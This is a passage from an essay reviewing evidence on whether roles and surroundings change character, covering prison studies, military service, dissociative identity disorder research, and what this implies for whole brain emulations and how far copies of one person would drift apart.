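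Reicher and Haslam explain these events with social identity theory, which holds that people act as members of a group when the group has become part of how they see themselves. Wearing a uniform does not automatically bring this about. The guards never came to see themselves as a group, but the prisoners did, and they grew more confident and less depressed. On this account, tyranny becomes attractive when groups fail, because people who can't make their own order work become more willing to accept someone else's.

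Participants' average score on a short measure of authoritarianism also rose over the week. The rise came from the men who were not planning to take over, and by the seventh day they scored about the same as the four who were. Some said afterwards that they would not have openly endorsed the harsher regime but had become less opposed to it. This is rare evidence of political attitudes changing within days, but the researchers measured the change during a crisis, among tired men, and it is unclear from the figures whether it lasted.

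Zimbardo (2006), in *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, questioned the legitimacy of research that television companies commission. He called Reicher and Haslam's study "scientifically irresponsible", according to Times Higher Education's *The changing of the guard*. Reicher and Haslam reply that the cameras were there throughout, so filming cannot explain why the men's behaviour changed from day to day.

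That answers the charge that the men were play-acting, but the guards may still have been mild at the start because they feared looking authoritarian to millions of possible viewers. At Stanford, the people watching wanted the guards to be tough. James's idea of an imagined judge fits both cases better than a natural tendency to play one's role, since the guards in each prison seem to have behaved partly with an audience in mind. Still, each study ran once with a handful of men, and Reicher and Haslam accept that different individuals might have produced quite different events.

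### Military service

A week is unlikely to change anyone's deepest goals. The Stanford prisoners' mood returned to normal as soon as they heard that the study was over, and follow-ups during the next year found that the harmful effects had been temporary. Roles that people hold for months or years are a better test of whether a role can change a person permanently.

Germany used to require young men to do either military or civilian service, usually for less than a year. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues used this requirement to study military training and personality in *Military training and personality trait development* (2012). According to Pacific Standard's *How the Military Can Change Personalities, Slightly*, they followed about 1,300 men for six years after they left school, and about 250 of them went into the military. The men described their own personalities four times.

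The men who chose the military were already less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience when they were at school. Without a record of their earlier personalities, anyone comparing soldiers with civilians would have mistaken some of these differences for effects of military service. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man* quotes Jackson saying that this self-selection makes research difficult, though there are methods for guarding against it.

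After allowing for these differences, Jackson and colleagues found that recruits came out of training less agreeable than comparable men who had done civilian service. They were still less agreeable five years later, after most had gone on to university or a job. Agreeableness usually rises in early adulthood, so the recruits may have become more agreeable too, but by less than the other men.

The effect was small. The Psychologist gives two effect sizes from the study, 0.32 and 0.21 standard deviations. If two groups differ by 0.32, a randomly chosen member of the more agreeable group will be more agreeable than a randomly chosen member of the other about 59% of the time. At 0.21, this falls to about 56%. Jackson told Medical Xpress (2012) that the changes appeared small but could still make a big difference in the men's lives.

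The other traits changed by similar amounts in both groups. Jackson and colleagues therefore suspect that most of the maturity people credit to the army comes from being a young adult.

This is fairly good evidence that a demanding role can leave a lasting mark on a trait. But the men chose their service, and matching can only correct for measured differences. They also rated themselves, and a man who has spent months among soldiers may judge his own kindness by a different standard, though it would be surprising if that effect alone lasted for five years.

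### Work and parenthood

Social investment theory, which Brent Roberts and colleagues developed, holds that people mature because they commit to adult roles. Working or raising a child rewards them for being reliable and patient, and eventually they become reliable and patient in the rest of their lives too.

The evidence on work gives the theory some support. In 2019 Jessika Golle and colleagues compared German teenagers who had started vocational training with others who had stayed at academic schools, matching the two groups on their earlier characteristics. Six years later, the vocational group was more conscientious. Its members were also less interested in investigative, social and enterprising activities, so the role had apparently narrowed what they cared about as well as making them more dependable.

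Eva Asselmann and Jule Specht found that people in the large German panel became more conscientious when they started work and less conscientious after they retired. Ageing may explain some of the later decline. But if having a job helped keep them conscientious, the trait depended partly on the role, and a copy of a diligent employee might not stay diligent without a job.

Parenthood, by contrast, hardly changes the five traits. Manon van Scheppingen and colleagues reported in 2016 that new parents in Australia had not matured faster than similar people without children, and Asselmann and Specht found little sign of faster maturing among new parents in Germany. General questionnaires could miss a change, though, because a father who became much more patient with his daughter but not with his colleagues would give nearly the same answers as before.

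### Conduct, traits and values

The strongest evidence is that roles change how people behave while they occupy them. At Stanford, similar men were randomly assigned to be guards or prisoners, and within days the two groups behaved very differently. But the guards in the BBC study and Lovibond's trained guards show that the title alone does not determine how the groups will differ, so Zimbardo's stronger claim, that cruelty follows naturally from the guard role, has poor support.

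There is reasonable evidence that some long-held roles change traits, by small amounts and mostly in young people. Military service and work both seem to have this effect, and parenthood mostly doesn't. A change of a third of a standard deviation leaves a person recognisable, but it might still matter in a job that depends on one narrow quality, such as a refusal to bully. None of these studies measured how the men treated people under their control.

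Values matter most for a motivational core, but researchers have tested them least. Anat Bardi and colleagues published the most useful study in 2014. They followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain, and asked whether people's values already suited the new life or came to suit it later. In all three groups, people had mostly chosen a life that already matched their values, so their new roles had little left to change. Values shifted more afterwards in people whose lives had changed more, and this was clearest among the migrants.

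All of those people had chosen their new lives. If someone else chose an emulated person's work, it might not fit that person's values at first, so these results may underestimate how much a role would change the person.

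## Whether dissociation shows several agents in one brain

People with dissociative identity disorder often say that they can't remember what they did that morning, and that somebody with a different name was in charge at the time. A guard in the Stanford prison experiment, by contrast, could remember what he had done on his shift. If one human brain can hold several agents, each with its own knowledge and aims and each able to direct the body, we should expect to find them in people with this disorder.

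Psychiatrists used to call dissociative identity disorder multiple personality disorder. To diagnose it, clinicians look for two or more distinct identity states and memory gaps beyond ordinary forgetting, which must cause distress or trouble functioning. *The Overlap of Dissociative Identity Disorder and Narcissistic Features in an Adolescent*, a 2026 case report, mentions another sign, a marked break in the person's control over their own behaviour.

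*Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) puts the prevalence of dissociative identity disorder at 1.5% of American adults in any one year and about 5% of people in psychiatric care. Reported rates range from 0.4% to 14%, so the figure depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. Clinicians diagnose many more women than men, although men report as many dissociative symptoms on questionnaires.

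### What patients report

In the surveys that Huntjens (2003) reviews in *Apparent Amnesia*, 95% to 100% of patients described blank spells lasting from seconds to years. A patient may come round in a bar among strangers who call her by another name, or find things at home that she doesn't remember buying.

The psychotherapist Phil Mollon describes a patient called Rebecca, who came to her session, curled up as if somebody were hurting her, and hid behind the chair. Later that day she phoned to apologise for missing the session. When Mollon told her she had been there, she decided he must be lying and couldn't understand why he would. Another of his patients had an identity called Alicia, who appeared one summer and asked what had happened to the snow, because it had been winter when she was last in the room.

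The patients in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) reported about 13 identities each on average, and one reported 39. Some pairs of identities claim to know nothing of each other. In other pairs, only one knows everything the other does. Therapists describe identities that go to work, look after the children, hold the memories of abuse or fight off attackers. Taken literally, these accounts describe separate agents.

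### Two explanations and attempts to combine them

The psychiatrist Frank Putnam and others who hold the trauma model think that the identities begin as a child's defence. A child whose parent abuses her depends for food and safety on the person she most needs to escape. She copes by keeping the abuse in a separate state, with its own memories, feelings and sense of who she is, and carries on with daily life in another. If the abuse continues, splitting becomes her response to stress in general, and she forms further identities for ordinary tasks. In a more specific version, structural dissociation, "apparently normal" personalities manage everyday life while "emotional" ones stay fixed in the past, ready to fight, flee or freeze.

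Between 89% and 97% of patients report childhood abuse, according to the surveys that Huntjens cites. These are mostly adults' memories, and critics suspect that some are false. A 2012 review by Constance Dalenberg and colleagues, which tried to answer these critics, found a moderate link between trauma and dissociation. The link remained when studies used objective evidence of trauma and when researchers allowed for how prone people were to fantasy. But most of that evidence concerns general dissociative symptoms, such as feeling unreal, so it is weak evidence about how a person comes to have named identities.

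Nicholas Spanos developed the main alternative, the sociocognitive model, which Scott Lilienfeld and Steven Jay Lynn later defended. On their account, a person with violent mood swings and an unsteady sense of self wants to know what is wrong with her. Films and books offer an explanation, and so does a therapist who asks whether another part of her would like to speak. Spanos thought the classic symptoms follow without further coaching once the patient learns just three rules, quoted in *Fact or Factitious?* (Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012). She has to behave as if several people share her body, act as if the person the therapist has been talking to doesn't know about the others, and become somebody else when the therapist gives a signal. Lilienfeld and colleagues see demonic possession as an earlier version of the same thing.

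This doesn't mean that patients are well or that they are lying. *Dreams and Dissociation* (van Heugten-van der Kloet and Lynn, 2020) reports that people with dissociative disorders are over 50% more impaired in work and relationships than people with other mental disorders.

Holders of the trauma model accept that culture shapes some details of the identities and that some patients imitate the disorder. They object that nobody has shown suggestion producing a genuine case, and *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* makes this argument at some length. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because no one could ethically try to produce a case. Nobody can randomly assign children to abuse either, so both sides rely on indirect evidence.

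The two sides have moved closer together. Bachrach and Huntjens report that recent versions of both models include inherited vulnerability, troubled families and lack of support. They add that the sociocognitive model now allows for childhood trauma in patients' histories, though not as the direct cause.

They favour a third account, the schema mode model, which borrows from both. A mode is a passing state of feeling, thinking and acting, such as feeling like a frightened child or attacking oneself like a harsh critic. Everyone moves between modes, but people with the disorder do so abruptly and avoid anything that reminds them of trauma. They also hold mistaken beliefs about their own memory, and so they experience their modes as separate people. This is close to Mischel's picture of one network with many states, but adds that the person has a wrong theory about it.

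Early treatment results seem to support this model but can't test it. Huntjens and her colleagues gave ten patients a therapy based on modes, and six of eight no longer met the criteria for the disorder at follow-up. The study had no comparison group, and a therapy that teaches people to call their identities modes will change how they answer a diagnostic interview, whether or not the identities themselves have changed.

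### Whether memories cross between identities

In two experiments from the 1990s, one of a patient's identities learned some material, and another, who claimed to know nothing about it, recalled almost none of it. Huntjens objected that this measures only what patients say they remember. She looked for tests in which a hidden memory would affect patients' answers whether or not they acknowledged it.

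She and her colleagues asked 118 clinicians in the Netherlands and Belgium to find patients who could switch between identities on request, and 31 women took part. One identity studied a list of vegetables, animals and flowers three times. The patient then switched, always in less than two minutes, and the second identity studied a new list of vegetables, animals and furniture. Learning one set of animals makes it harder to learn another soon afterward, because the old words compete with the new ones. An identity with no access to the first list should not have this difficulty.

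In 21 patients, the second identity claimed to know nothing of the first list, but that list still interfered with their performance on the second. On their first attempt, their average score for vegetables and animals, which were on both lists, fell from 3.90 on the first list to 2.93 on the second. Their score for the category that changed stayed about the same (3.82 and 3.95). This pattern didn't differ significantly from that of 25 ordinary women or 25 simulators, who had watched a documentary, invented a second identity and practised switching for a week. The simulators couldn't suppress the interference even though they were trying to look amnesic.

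A week later, each patient's second identity had to pick out the words she had seen in the experiment. Patients recognised 50% of the words that only the other identity had studied, and wrongly claimed to recognise 14% of words that nobody had studied. They tended to think that the other identity's words came from their own list.

A partial memory barrier between identities is still possible. Patients recognised 65% of their own identity's words and 50% of the other's, a gap of 15 points, compared with 3 points for ordinary women. That difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The simulators had a gap of 11 points, so pretending to be somebody else may be enough to produce a gap.

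Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, gave 22 patients a multiple-choice test on material that another identity had learned. On a test with four choices per question, for example, a person who knows nothing will get about 75% wrong, so anyone who gets 90% wrong over many questions must be using memory of the right answers to avoid them. The patients chose wrong answers more often than chance, as did people told to fake amnesia. But the two groups picked different wrong answers, and Huntjens and colleagues concluded that the patients held false beliefs about their own memory rather than following a careful plan to deceive.

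In the 2012 experiment, nine patients, each in an identity that claimed amnesia, had to press "yes" for three words they had just learned and "no" for everything else, as fast as they could. Some of the other words were facts that a different identity had given about herself, such as a favourite food or a friend's name. People are slower to say no to words that matter to them. The patients took 461 milliseconds to reject irrelevant words, 487 to reject the other identity's facts, and 491 to reject facts about the identity they were in. For 27 ordinary women with no second identity, the words in the first two groups were all irrelevant, and the times for the two groups differed by only 3 milliseconds.

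A slower reaction could come from a faint familiarity that the patient can't put into words. Huntjens and colleagues doubt this, because patients didn't rate the other identity's facts as significantly more relevant to them than the irrelevant words. But with only nine patients this is weak evidence, and the average rating was higher for the other identity's facts (3.67 against 2.64 on a nine-point scale).

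*Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021) describes a memory test that used short stories, which are closer to ordinary experience than word lists. Twelve Australian patients with dissociative identity disorder heard one story in each of two identities, about surfing the internet at home or feeding ducks in a park, and repeated every sentence as if it were happening to them. About 45 minutes later, the identity who had heard the first story was tested on both. Fourteen actors did the same while pretending to have the disorder, with a $50 voucher for the most convincing. Another 20 people heard both stories as themselves, and 21 heard only one. The table shows how much of the second story each group recognised.

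| Experiment | Patients, other identity's material | Patients, own material | Simulators, other identity's material | People who learned both sets as themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists, after a week | 50% | 65% | 69% | 91% |
| Stories, after about 45 minutes | 35% | 67% | 1% | 88% |

The simulators probably performed so differently in the two experiments because two similar word lists are hard to tell apart after a week, whereas it is easy to remember which story had ducks in it and deny having heard it. Low recognition in the story test is therefore no evidence of amnesia, since the simulators recognised only 1%. High recognition does count against amnesia, because the 21 people who had heard only one story recognised just 2% of the other. The patients could have looked amnesic by pressing "no" but often pressed "yes", which suggests that many of them weren't pretending.

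The patients also varied widely around the 35% average. In a *Correction* (2026) to their paper, Marsh and colleagues doubled the standard deviation from 18 to 36 percentage points. With that average and spread, at least one of the 12 patients must have recognised about two thirds or more of the other identity's story, and at least one less than a fifth. Perhaps some patients have real amnesia and others don't, or perhaps some were more willing than others to admit that a sentence looked familiar. The test can't distinguish amnesia from unwillingness, because in both cases the patient doesn't report recognising the sentence.

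Defenders of the trauma model can reply that ducks and vegetables are the wrong test material, since the barriers exist to keep out pain. Huntjens and colleagues have also found transfer between identities for trauma-related words and for words that they had trained one identity to find pleasant or unpleasant, but these are not the patient's own memories of abuse. Some evidence from real memories does suggest barriers. In 1995, Richard Bryant described a patient whose adult identity reported no memories of abuse and whose nine-year-old identity reported no memories of the recent past. But he relied on what each identity said, and the reliability of such reports is in dispute.

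### What the brain scans compare

Reinders and colleagues tested whether healthy people could reproduce the bodily differences between identities. They compared 11 patients with 18 healthy women who pretended to have the disorder. Ten of the healthy women were highly prone to fantasy and eight were not, because sceptics attribute the disorder partly to a vivid imagination. Everyone listened to recordings of a neutral memory and a traumatic one, first in one identity and then in another, while the researchers measured heart rate, blood pressure and blood flow in the brain. One identity was supposed to be calm and detached from the trauma, and the other to remember it.

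Neither group of simulators reproduced the patients' patterns. Reinders and colleagues concluded that the disorder doesn't have a sociocultural origin, but this goes well beyond the result. The simulators had reported no history of trauma, so the memory they listened to can't have been comparable to the patients'. And the sociocognitive model concerns distressed people who have believed for years that they are several people, which is very different from acting a part for a scan. A person with a phobia of spiders also reacts in ways an actor can't copy, and nobody concludes that this person is two agents, one frightened and one calm.

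Later studies added people with post-traumatic stress disorder, which makes the comparison fairer. In *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder*, Vissia, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) tested 14 patients with dissociative identity disorder, 16 simulators, 16 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 16 healthy people on a task that requires remembering items from up to three steps earlier. Patients missed more responses in their trauma-related identity than in their neutral one, and simulators didn't. But both groups were about 75 milliseconds slower in the trauma-related identity, so simulators could reproduce some of the difference between identities.

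Parts of the left frontal cortex were active during the task in healthy people and in the patients' neutral identity, but not in the patients' trauma-related identity or in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. This is decent evidence that the change of state is real, but it isn't evidence of a second agent, because people with post-traumatic stress disorder show the same lack of activity and aren't thought to have one.

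The newest study in the series, *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder* (Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), compared 14 patients with 14 actors, 14 healthy people and 14 people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants read individually chosen words, some related to their own trauma. In one task they decided whether a word applied to them, and in the other only whether it contained a capital letter, as in "asSault". Patients responded more slowly than the other groups and showed increased activity in frontal and parietal areas. Strouza and colleagues interpret both findings as a sign that patients were avoiding the trauma, and as support for the authenticity of their experiences.

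Slow responses are a poor guide to authenticity, since depression and medication can also slow people down. Some of the brain results also passed only a loose threshold, p < 0.005 uncorrected for multiple comparisons. A scan like this has very roughly 50,000 measured points, so about 250 would pass by chance if there were no real effect. The researchers ignored clusters of fewer than eight points, which removes many of these false positives but probably not all.

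Bachrach and Huntjens cite a review of 33 studies that could not trace dissociation to a few distinctive brain regions, and say no reliable biological marker exists. They lean towards the view that identities are not separate, but Reinders's group has not produced a scan that could identify a patient either.

### Separate memory, separate goals and separate control

The evidence is strongest on memory, and it counts against separate stores. Words, personal facts, stories and learned feelings have all crossed between identities that claimed to share nothing. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that a patient in one identity may not use what she knows in another. This matters because an agent who can't draw on a memory when deciding what to do will often act like one who never had it. Wherever Rebecca's memory of her session was, it didn't inform what she said to Mollon on the telephone.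 The laboratory results suggest, though, that a prompt can often bring back part of such a memory.

There is hardly any evidence on whether the identities have separate goals beyond what patients and therapists say, and their accounts are ambiguous. An identity that freezes and another that goes to work could both be trying to keep the person safe, as Schwartz claims of the parts he finds in everybody. The identities in the memory experiments cooperated with the researchers and switched on request, which suggests some shared purpose, but the researchers had selected patients who could do this.

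A better test would let one identity decide privately how to spend some money in a month's time, and later let another identity change the decision without knowing who had made it. Simulators and people in altered moods would have to take the same test. A reversal alone would prove little, because Tom also reverses himself when he plans to wait for £100 and then takes £60. The researchers would also have to ask whether each identity, when calm and informed, still rejected what the other wanted.

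Different states seem to direct the body at different times, and the switching isn't entirely voluntary. Of the 19 patients Marsh and colleagues tested, three couldn't switch between identities, and a third identity interfered in three others. But ordinary people also lose control when they panic, and a single system that changes state can explain how control passes from one identity to another.

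Two identities acting at once would be much harder to explain with a single agent. If one could sort words while the other followed a story, with neither slowing the other down, that would be good evidence for two agents. Some patients say that two identities can be present together, so there are people to test, but nobody seems to have run the experiment.

I think the evidence best fits a single agent whose states change abruptly and who sincerely overestimates how separate those states are. This conclusion is fairly secure for stored memories but more tentative for goals and control, where we lack the experiments that would settle the question.

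### What a rare disorder shows about everybody else

Researchers can't infer how ordinary minds work from the existence of dissociative identity disorder alone. The disorder could be the extreme end of a range that includes everyone, like high blood pressure, or a distinct condition, like a broken leg. Bromberg and the schema mode theorists think it belongs on such a range. The usual samples can't confirm this, because researchers recruit patients from one end of the scale and healthy people from the other. On a questionnaire about dissociative experiences that runs from 0 to 100, Marsh's patients averaged 61 and her healthy participants 11, but that gap would appear whether or not many people score in between.

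The patients in these studies are also unusual even among people with the disorder. They were all women, and most had been in treatment for years, almost nine on average in the 2012 experiment. Their identities had to be able to read, sit through a test and switch on request. Years of talking to a therapist about identities might make a patient better at this, and nobody has measured the same people before they started therapy.

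The way the disorder is diagnosed also limits this evidence. Marsh and colleagues gave four of their actors the structured interview they used to confirm the disorder, and all four qualified for the diagnosis.

The patients show that a human brain can support a person who answers to several names, disowns some of her own acts, and sincerely denies knowing things that measurably affect her answers. Whichever explanation of the disorder is right, this means a person's honest report of what they know, want or would never do can be systematically mistaken. The experiments don't show that a brain can hold two agents with memories sealed off from each other, but they covered only a few dozen people and mostly harmless material, so they don't rule it out either.

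On the trauma model, separate identities form in early childhood, before a child has developed a single sense of self, so an adult who has one should be at little risk of developing the disorder. On the sociocognitive model, an adult can learn to live as several people from a persuasive therapist and a culture that expects it. The sociocognitive model therefore gives more reason to worry about people who don't have the disorder, including an emulated person under great strain whose companions keep telling her that she is several people.

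## What an emulated person would carry over

An emulated person would begin with whatever character the scanned brain had, whether that was one core, a lasting pattern of responses or several loosely linked selves. They would then live in surroundings no human has known, but all the evidence about character comes from people with human bodies, most of whom had homes to go back to.

### Copying the whole response system

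What a person does depends on the situation, on everything that has happened to them so far, and on some random noise:

act = f(situation, history, noise)

*f* stands for whatever in the brain turns history, situation and noise into behaviour. A faithful copy has the same *f* as the original and, on the day of the scan, the same history, so in any situation it would do what the original would have done, apart from differences due to noise.

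An emulation would also carry over how a person would respond to situations the original never met. Suppose Mara has run a hospital for thirty years, always under a board that could overrule her. If the board vanished, she might become more careful, or she might become a tyrant. Neither she nor the board knows how she would respond, because she has never been in that situation. An emulation of her would still have the same disposition, along with her patience and sense of humor.

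*Alignment as uploading with more steps* counts this as an advantage, since a copy facing a new task uses the same brain the original would have used. That is a good reason to expect the copy to resemble Mara, but it gives no reason to expect Mara to behave well.

If she has worked 5,000 days without a serious lapse of honesty, then by a statistical rule of thumb her chance of a lapse on another such day is probably below 3 in 5,000. That is reassuring for one woman, but a thousand copies of her, each working 250 days a year, would work 250,000 such days a year, and 150 lapses a year would still be consistent with her record. Her record puts no upper limit on the chance of a lapse on kinds of days she never had.

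The argument also assumes that the model leaves out nothing important. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, define emulations as systems that mirror the brain's causal structure "to a selected level of detail", which means someone has to choose that level. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to do useful work. A company might stop improving Mara's copy once it could manage a budget, before anyone noticed that it no longer minded when patients died.

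Even a perfect copy matches the original only at the start. History keeps growing, and *f* changes as the brain learns.

### What each view predicts

Trait researchers would expect Mara's copy to keep her rank relative to other people. If she was more honest than nine in ten of her colleagues, she should still be after everyone had uploaded. She might still be less honest than before, since the ranking can stay the same while everyone becomes less honest.

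Situationists would expect the copy to do roughly what most people would do in its position. That is hard to predict, because nobody has seen how people behave as software. Psychiatrists badly underestimated obedience in Milgram's experiment, even though a laboratory was a familiar setting to them. Situationism does make one testable prediction, that a kind person and a harsh one would become hard to tell apart if both were uploaded and given the same job.

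Mischel and Shoda's theory predicts that the copy would keep its if-then profile, as long as situations kept their meaning. Ana, who gives way to anyone who can dismiss her, would presumably give way to anyone who could switch her off. But some of her old situations would disappear, and she would face new ones that don't closely resemble anything in her past, such as an argument with someone who has her childhood memories. Her network of beliefs, feelings and goals would still produce a response, but nobody could predict it from her earlier behaviour.

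If Bromberg is right, the scan would capture every self-state, including those inactive on the day of the scan, and the copy's surroundings would determine which ones became active. If a man's gentlest self appears only with his daughter, his copy might never show that self without meeting her. The copy would still have that self, and a test of its memories would show that it remembered her.

Even a perfect scan could produce a copy that behaves unlike the person everybody knew. To tell this apart from a faulty scan, engineers could first run the copy in a close replica of the original's ordinary life. If it behaved normally there and strangely elsewhere, the original would probably have behaved strangely in those other conditions too, though a fault that showed up only under unusual conditions would produce the same pattern.

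### Losing the surroundings that kept a person steady

Mara has helped to keep herself consistent by choosing hospital work, marrying someone who shares her views and dropping the friends who drank too much. Wright and Jackson found that such choices help to keep a sizeable number of people consistent. Other people also help to keep her consistent. Her staff expect her to be fair and would complain if she weren't, and her husband would notice if she came home pleased about something shabby she had done.

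The evidence on how much people's behavior depends on being watched is mixed. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported in 1994 that most people dividing money with a stranger gave nothing when even the experimenter could not find out who gave what. In 2012 Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder found that hiding people's choices from the experimenter made no significant difference. Neither experiment separated participants from their friends and families, who expect most of us to live up to our reputations.

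A change of surroundings can change conduct. Lee Robins and colleagues followed up American soldiers who had served in Vietnam, where about one in five became addicted to narcotics. Only about 5% of those men became addicted again in their first year at home, far fewer than nearly everyone had expected. The change of surroundings doesn't explain all of this, because heroin was harder to get at home and the army had made the men stop before they left. Still, the men's addiction in Vietnam was a poor guide to how they would behave at home.

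In research published in 2005, Wendy Wood and colleagues studied students who moved to a new university. Habits such as exercising and watching television survived the move when the settings for them were similar. When the settings changed, what the students did depended more on their intentions. A new life may therefore give someone's goals more control over their behaviour for a while, which could make that behaviour better or worse depending on the goals.

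An emulated person could lose more than a student does by changing university. Hunger, tiredness and illness shape what people want from hour to hour, and engineers would have to decide which of these to simulate. Living at the same pace as other people might be the hardest thing to replace. If a copy ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, a friend who took one minute to answer a question would seem to take nearly 17 hours. The copy could keep its human friends only as pen friends, and most of its company would have to be other emulated people.

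An emulation's length of life would also be new. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma whose hardware never ages but whose mind works much worse after more than a hundred years without a reset. Emma is fictional, and her decline can't be checked against human lives because hardly anyone has lived that long.

Engineers can also supply surroundings. They could give Mara's copy a body that tires in the evening, a house like her own, a husband who had also uploaded, and a clock that ran at normal speed. Such a copy might lead a steadier life than the original, whose husband could die or whose hospital could close. This reply is strong, but accepting it means losing much of what makes emulations attractive, because a copy living at human speed in a human town does about as much work as a human.

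### People who have been cut off

Some people have lost part of what an emulated person could lose, and prisoners in solitary confinement are the most extreme cases, but no one has lost all of it.

Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in an isolation unit at Pelican Bay prison in California. In a 2003 paper he reported that 88% described irrational anger, 61% violent fantasies and 41% hallucinations. He thinks people need others to confirm who they are, and that some isolated prisoners become unsure who they are. He also describes prisoners who came to rely so heavily on the institution's controls that they struggled to govern their own behaviour.

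Haney had no measurements from before the men were isolated, and officials had chosen them for isolation because they seemed dangerous. A Colorado study led by Maureen O'Keefe tested 247 prisoners repeatedly over about a year. On average, those in solitary did not deteriorate more than the comparison groups. Critics replied that many of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation, which would hide a difference. Solitary confinement seems to harm some people severely, but the size of the average effect is uncertain.

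Polar crews, by contrast, are volunteers screened by doctors. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues found that about one in twenty people who spent the winter at American Antarctic stations developed a diagnosable psychiatric disorder. Many more slept badly, became irritable or had trouble concentrating. Some seemed to benefit, and Navy men who had wintered there were later hospitalized less often than comparable men who had not.

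In a 2003 review, Palinkas wrote that psychological measures taken before an Antarctic winter poorly predicted mood and behaviour during it, and he put more weight on conditions at the station. People who rely on an emulated person's record should have a similar worry, that the record may not predict how the emulation behaves in new conditions. But Antarctic programmes' screening removes the applicants most likely to struggle, which makes prediction harder, as screening also did in the Stanford prison study.

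People can respond very differently to the same isolation. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported that one of them had symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, two accounted for 85% of the conflicts that the crew noticed, and two others seemed hardly affected.

An earlier 105-day mission is one of the few isolation studies that measured values. Gro Sandal and colleagues gave its six crew members a values questionnaire at intervals and found no sign that their values grew more alike. In the last 35 days, when the crew had more autonomy, they blamed more of their tension on differences over pleasure, kindness and tradition. With only six people, this is weak evidence that close confinement doesn't quickly wear away what people care about.

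Migrants lose their surroundings for longer. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues questioned Ingrian Finns, a Finnish-descended minority in Russia, before and after they moved to Finland. After the move, the migrants rated security and universalism as more important than before, and power and achievement as less important. When they were questioned again later, some of these changes had reversed. If that pattern is general, a person's values can change during upheaval and then partly return to what they were, as one would expect if they had a core.

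Shorter stays abroad change people less, but studying them helps explain why people change. In a 2013 study of about 1,100 German students, Julia Zimmermann and Franz Neyer found that those who went abroad became more open and agreeable, and less neurotic, than those who stayed. The new friends they made abroad accounted for much of the difference, so their surroundings seem to have affected them mainly through the people they met.

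Migration is the best of these parallels because it lasts and researchers have measured migrants' values as well as their distress. But migrants keep their bodies, usually choose where they go, and arrive in a place where other humans already know how to live. Prisoners and crew members expect to come home. An emulated person might have none of these advantages, so the human cases probably understate how disorienting emulation would be.

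### Two copies and ten different years

*Can software suffer?*, a Cision press release about an article by Sandberg, lists the identity of several emulations running in parallel as an open question. For someone who relies on the emulations' judgement, a more practical question is how long two copies of a trusted person stay alike.

Suppose engineers make two copies of Ana, who, as before, scores 2 out of 10 for firmness with her boss and 8 with her friends. The first copy gets a job in which four conversations in five are with people who can dismiss her, so her average is 3.2. The second has four conversations in five with equals, so her average is 6.8. Their colleagues would say they had become different people, but neither has changed, and if they swapped jobs, their averages would swap too.

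Ten years later, the copies' characters might really differ. Suppose the first has learned that objecting is pointless, and now scores 1 with a boss and 5 with friends, while the second has found that most bosses back down, and scores 4 and 9. Swapping jobs would no longer make each behave like the other, which could be tested by putting both copies in the same two settings.

Studies of how people change over time give a rough idea of how far two copies of a person might drift apart. Suppose people's scores on a trait correlate at *r* with their scores ten years earlier. In standard units, the later score is *r* times the earlier one plus a change with a variance of 1 − r². Two copies made at the time of the earlier score share the first part. If their changes are unrelated, the difference between their later scores has a variance of 2(1 − r²), compared with 2 for two strangers. The copies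 therefore differ √(1 − r²) times as much as strangers do, and across many copied people the two copies' scores would correlate at r².

The table applies this to the figures for traits and values from earlier.

| Figure | Person now and earlier | One copy and the other | Copies differ, compared with two strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values over 12 years, highest plausible figure after correction | 0.83 | 0.69 | 56% as much |
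| Traits over 10 years, corrected for measurement error | 0.71 | 0.50 | 70% as much |
| Values over 12 years, uncorrected | 0.44 | 0.19 | 90% as much |
| Traits over 50 years from adolescence, corrected | 0.29 | 0.08 | 96% as much |

On the corrected figure for traits, the copies would be about as alike after ten years as adult identical twins, whose scores on the five traits correlate at roughly 0.5. After fifty years they would be little more alike than strangers. A copy running 100 times faster than a human would live through ten years in about five weeks.

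These figures are a weak guide to how far copies would drift apart, and could be too high or too low. Some of the change in people's traits comes from ageing or other slow processes that both copies would share. If half of it did, the copies would differ only 50% as much as strangers after ten years. The fifty-year figure also started with teenagers, so it probably overstates how far copies of an adult would drift. On the other hand, two emulated lives might have much less in common than two human lives in the same country, for example if one copy spent a decade alone with a database while the other governed a city.

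Two copies could also score alike on every questionnaire and disagree about the one order that mattered.

The similarity between copies of an emulated person affects how useful they are to each other. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld imagines making 19 copies of an emulated person and having all 20 play a game in which each decides whether to give to the others. Because they shared every experience until a moment ago, they would mostly make the same choice, so each could treat her own choice as good evidence of what the others would do. For this reason, he expects recent copies to trust one another more and to work together a lot.

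But people who decide alike are poor checks on one another. If *n* people's judgements correlate at *r*, averaging them cancels out individual quirks about as well as averaging *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] people who judge independently. Twenty copies made this morning, with *r* at 1, are equivalent to one person. After ten years apart, with *r* at 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.9. Drift gives an employer a little more independent judgement, but from copies whose characters nobody has tested since the scan.

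### What writers on emulation expect

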